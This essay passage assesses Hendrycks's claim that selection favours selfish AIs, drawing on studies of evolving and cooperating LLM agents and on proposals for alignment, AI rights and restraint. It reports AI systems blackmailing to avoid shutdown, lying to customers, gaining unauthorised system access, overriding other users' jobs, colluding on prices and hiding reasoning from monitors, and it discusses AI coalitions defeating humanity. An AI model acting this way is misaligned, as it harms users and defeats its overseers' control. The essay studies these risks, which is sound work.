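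AIs may also acquire morals without discovering them by reason. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from text people wrote. This could happen even if no moral claim is objectively true, and the resulting values are more likely to suit humans. But an AI may learn what people value and not act on it. El and Zou's models had presumably learned that lying to customers is wrong, but training them for sales made them lie more in most cases.

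### Does the argument need selfish motives?

An AI can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without having selfish motives. Parents who care for their children out of love also spread their own genes by doing so. Conversely, a childless surgeon who saves other people's children purely for the money is altruistic in the evolutionary sense but has a selfish motive. If people prefer to keep and copy AIs that care about them, caring about people increases an AI's fitness, and selection could favour AIs that truly do.

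Much of Hendrycks's argument survives this objection because he defines selfishness by its effects. For the same reason, Heylighen's main criticism doesn't apply to this part of the argument. Heylighen holds that living things have drives for survival and dominance because they must constantly maintain themselves, whereas language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. Even if he is right, an AI without those drives could still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, just as a liver fluke harms the ant it infects without having any ambitions.

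Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed how selection can harm customers without any bad motive. They gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Each new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

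One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another charged agents one unit for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) they produced but nothing for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent as they wrote less. The agents didn't know the payment rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. In a control condition without selection, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs this change was not statistically significant.

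The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that harmful traits can spread without intent. It equally supports the view that buyers' choices matter most, since selection made the agents very accurate when the market fined them for errors. Customers who cannot recognize wrong answers are worse off because they cannot impose that fine.

Hendrycks's stronger claims do depend on AIs' motives. He concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", and he thinks the danger is greatest when AIs intend to act selfishly, because they can then anticipate people's countermeasures. Selection for fitness alone doesn't guarantee that AIs will lack that motivation or intend to be selfish. He could answer that an AI that only pretends to care has more options, like the lax agent in his story. But to pretend successfully, an AI must be patient, understand its situation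 and deceive well, and developers might remove selfish motives before their models can do all that. An AI that cares about people could also break a rule to protect them.

Caring about people still slows an AI's growth if it uses up resources. An AI that grows by 10 per cent per generation when it reinvests everything would grow by only 9 per cent if it spent a tenth of its gains on people. In about 76 generations, its numbers would halve relative to those of a rival that spent nothing on people. It could avoid this by waiting until the competition ended to help people, but until then they would get no more from it than from its selfish rival.

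### Can wealthy AIs afford to be kind?

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), Vallstrom explains morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and argues that evolving AIs will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. Cooperation becomes more advantageous as wealth and safety increase, because additional resources bring less and less benefit and sharing them requires less sacrifice. This may also be why no alien civilisation has visibly colonised the galaxy, the puzzle in the title.

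Suppose the value of resources to their owner grows with the square root of the amount. An AI with 4 units then loses about 0.27 in value by giving one away, while an AI with 100 units loses only 0.05. A person with nothing gains 1 from receiving the unit. But if the person later returns a unit, the rich AI gains only about 0.05, roughly what it lost by giving, so wealth doesn't make direct reciprocity worthwhile. Wealth could still help kindness survive where something else favours it, such as a good reputation.

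The argument also assumes that additional resources bring diminishing returns in fitness as well as in comfort. A rich person has little use for a tenth house, but an AI that can run a copy of itself on each additional computer may gain as much fitness from the thousandth computer as from the first. Vallstrom also thinks old societies may eventually give way to super-AIs, so the future he describes is not necessarily a human one.

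### Experiments with language models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation evolves among language models playing a donation game. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs. One agent in each pair decided how much to donate, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last donation, and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had done. No agent met the same partner twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. The better-performing half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten-generation experiment five times for each of three models that were current in 2024.

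Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, the first generation donated between 50 and 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Average resources declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs, and the Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made some gains before cooperation fell sharply. When donors could also spend resources to punish recipients, the Claude agents became richer, while the Gemini agents punished each other in 14 per cent of encounters and became poorer.

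Selection may not fully explain Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model's own tendencies could have raised donations. Pilgrim and colleagues included their control condition to separate selection from this kind of drift. The larger limitation is that the game contained no humans. Agents saw donations as percentages, which would have favoured humans because a poor but generous player could keep a good reputation. Nobody has tested whether that would protect people who had almost nothing to give.

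In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used up to five models and 77 scenarios to study agents that each act for a different user. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams of agents that could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for computing jobs that was too small for all of them. In another, programmers competed to get their corrections into a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The figures for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value, and those for the clinic measure how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

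| Setting and model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

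Many agents failed to act. As computing-budget teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. These takeovers were unpleasant for the affected users, but episodes with them usually scored higher overall. Simple measures helped a lot. Adding a team lead improved results in the computing setting, and clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95.3 per cent.

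This experiment involved no selection, so it cannot show what would evolve, but it does show that people can suffer when their AIs fail to cooperate with one another. Better cooperation among AIs can be good for humans as long as each AI works for someone. Hendrycks's worry applies to AIs that no longer depend on the people they serve.

Even AIs that work for somebody can cooperate in ways that harm other people. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian (2026) in which a language model gave strategic advice to two agents in a market, and the agents used the advice to coordinate their prices. Such agents may serve their owners well while customers pay more. Vallinder and Hughes recognised the same problem and asked how developers could build agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against humans.

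## Can Hendrycks's remedies survive the pressures he describes?

Hendrycks proposes several ways to counteract selection and admits that all of them have flaws. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which block light when stacked if their holes are in different places. If each of five safeguards missed one dangerous AI in five, and their failures were independent, a dangerous AI would have about one chance in 3,000 of getting past them all. Competition threatens that independence, because a company in a hurry has the same reason to skimp on all five.

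### Goals and the moral parliament

A training objective is the rule that scores an AI's behaviour while it learns. In Hendrycks's example, a boat-racing game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. One AI learned to circle, hitting the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the race, but it outscored the agents that followed the course.

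AIs can also do harm by following their objectives as intended. An AI trained to be as helpful as possible could leave people unable to manage without it, and a repressive government could train AIs on values that keep it in power. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one set of values. The AI simulates a debate among delegates for different moral theories, giving each theory seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, and follows the outcome.

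Suppose utilitarians have 40 seats out of 100, and Kantians and virtue ethicists have 30 each. The utilitarians lack the majority needed to replace humans, and the Kantians care more about sparing people than about whether they flourish. The utilitarians and Kantians can therefore agree that humans will survive and live as well as possible, which is better for people than what either group would do alone.

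But the deal depends on how the seats are divided. With 51 seats, the utilitarians could win every majority vote without offering the other delegates anything. Whoever trains the AI allots the seats, and a company that is losing customers to a less scrupulous rival has a reason to allot them differently. Hendrycks says only that a moral parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely.

### A conscience, and ways to look inside

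Training scores only behaviour, so it can miss selfish traits that an AI hides. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. It would work even when nobody was watching, provided the agent could not disable it. But a conscience limits the agent's options, as the strict rule does in Hendrycks's story about the two firms, and a company can easily leave out a separate module.

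Researchers could also inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of deception or harmful plans. Hendrycks warns that neural networks may be too complex for people to understand, and suggests using other neural networks to inspect them. Such inspection has become more urgent since he wrote, because developers who rely on reading what a model writes will miss more of its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

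Even a perfect reading of an AI's beliefs might not reveal that its plans are dangerous. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because liars who believe their own lies are harder to catch. Similarly, an AI that believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass an honesty test.

Recent incidents make this worry less speculative. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning could defeat an honesty test in the same way as the self-deception Trivers described, although it differs in that nothing suggests it helped the models avoid detection.

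### Can developers train good motives?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. Averaged over three tests, the misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

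The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, and to about 1 per cent with more data of that kind. Examples of an AI advising people on dilemmas they faced worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit, even though the examples looked nothing like the tests. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

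These results count against the view that training can only teach an AI to pass the tests it is given. The improvements also lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Competition can lead to that kind of training, as it did when El and Zou's models learned to win customers.

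Others have had less success. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and the choice of documents made little difference on realistic tests. Lindsey also cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So developers can sometimes instil motives that carry over to new situations, but they cannot yet do so reliably.

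### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks argues that good motives would not be enough, because agents can together produce results that none of them wants. Every fisher may want the fish to survive, yet each gains by catching more. So he also proposes an institution, the AI Leviathan, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force.

Hendrycks hopes that a coalition of AIs, with human help, could restrain any AI that tried to seize power. The idea draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that humans escaped the rule of the strongest by banding together against would-be tyrants. Weapons helped, since they let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for such a coalition early, because security is hard to add later, as the history of the internet shows.

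A Leviathan fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, which depends on how unequal they are. Suppose the second-strongest AI has half the power of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. With four AIs, the weaker three together have 1.08 times the power of the strongest, just enough to outweigh it. But if the second has a quarter of the strongest one's power, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, the others combined never reach two-thirds of its power, however many join. There may also be fewer independent agents than AIs. A million copies of three models may behave more like three agents than a million, since identical copies have the strongest evolutionary reason to side with one another.

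If the coalition does form and is strong enough to defeat the most powerful AI, it is probably strong enough to defeat humanity too. Hendrycks acknowledges that collusion against humans would be catastrophic, but he thinks a group of AIs with different goals may be less risky than a single powerful one.

To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants AIs and humans to depend on each other, as corals and algae do. The algae give the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic material they produce, in return for shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. Humans have little to offer advanced AIs, so he suggests creating a dependency artificially, for example by designing AIs that work properly only if people are doing well. He expects AIs to evolve a way around this eventually. The Leviathan could punish AIs that escaped the dependency, but its own members would benefit from escaping too.

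### An institution among agents

No one has built an AI Leviathan, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested simpler institutions in *Aligning AI Teams*. They had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the work or a project manager divided it among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and catching enough cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 of them, for an average of $1,445.

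Teams sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 for the two weaker models. Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

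The sepsis teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between the two. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

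This supports Hendrycks's claim that agents which behave well alone can behave badly together, and shows that an institution can correct the problem. But this case is much easier than the one he worries about, because all the agents were cooperative and none tried to get around the safety lead. The remedy also gave one agent authority over the others' work, whereas a Leviathan is supposed to stop any one agent from becoming too powerful.

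### Would legal rights make AIs safer?

Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer or would deserve rights. He thinks humans and AIs might someday share society fairly. But if the law protected AIs too early, people would lose much of their ability to influence which AIs spread.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AIs some rights would protect humans. They think humans and AIs are currently likely to be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, and whichever side attacked would lose the gains from future ones. A right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have,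 would do little for human safety.

Suppose trade with humans brings an AI 1 unit a year, and each year there is a 0.9 chance that the trade will continue for another. The AI can expect 10 units in total from trading, so it would attack for a net gain of 20 but not for 8. Contract rights make the trade possible, but they don't reduce what an AI could gain by taking everything. Hall's argument from comparative advantage has the same weakness.

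Letting AIs own property could also strengthen the selection that worries Hendrycks. An AI with its own money could rent computers to run more copies of itself, and so compete for resources without humans choosing which AIs get copied. Lawmakers might let AIs trade but forbid them to copy themselves, though an AI with money could pay someone to break that rule.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers a partial compromise in which AIs could have rights and people could still lawfully switch off dangerous ones. Existing law already balances rights against one another and allows restrictions after due process. The article also suggests that advanced AIs may be less willing to cooperate if people treat them as objects to delete at will. The compromise answers the fear that rights would outlaw shutdown, but it is a weaker answer to Hendrycks's concern about populations of AIs, because an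 AI could make many copies of itself while a court was considering its case.

### Restraint between states

Hendrycks also wants governments to approve AIs before release, as American regulators do with aircraft. He wants the rules for AI in place before a disaster, whereas aviation rules usually follow crashes. But a national regulator cannot restrain foreign rivals, so he urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures".

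One of Hendrycks's examples shows why rivals might want to agree to limit their AIs' autonomy. Leaders at war believe they will certainly lose if they deny their AIs the autonomy that the enemy's AIs have, and that granting it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. They may reasonably take the risk. If both sides do, neither gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent if the risks are independent. Both would be better off if neither granted that autonomy, provided each could check what the other was doing.

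Hendrycks later proposed a form of restraint that requires less trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that tried would have to expect rivals to sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The three men called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

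This resembles a Leviathan made of states, in which the weaker states combine against the one that is pulling ahead. It might prevent a sudden bid for supremacy, but it is less suited to the gradual process in Hendrycks's earlier paper, where thousands of firms each hand over a few more decisions to AIs. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making one's own country more competitive. Making one's country more competitive is hard to reconcile with his earlier call to extinguish competitive pressures.

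### Companies that slow down

Anthropic is the clearest test of whether a company can restrain itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which safer companies attract better staff and rivals have to copy their practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In evolutionary terms, he is trying to make safety part of a company's fitness. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

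In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which fits Hendrycks's prediction that competition weakens safety measures even at careful companies. His Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

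Anthropic's next step fits it less well. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026).

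The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Lifland is more hopeful about another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. He estimates that if these waits continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, they would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half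 to five months.

Amodei would also require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could block dangerous models, including those used only inside companies, which goes further than approving products before release. These rules would bind Anthropic's American rivals as well as Anthropic.

The two disagree about what to do beyond that. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed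 and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

Governments have taken only small steps towards such an agreement. Amodei welcomes American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks would help rivals verify each other's restraint but would not by themselves slow any of them down.
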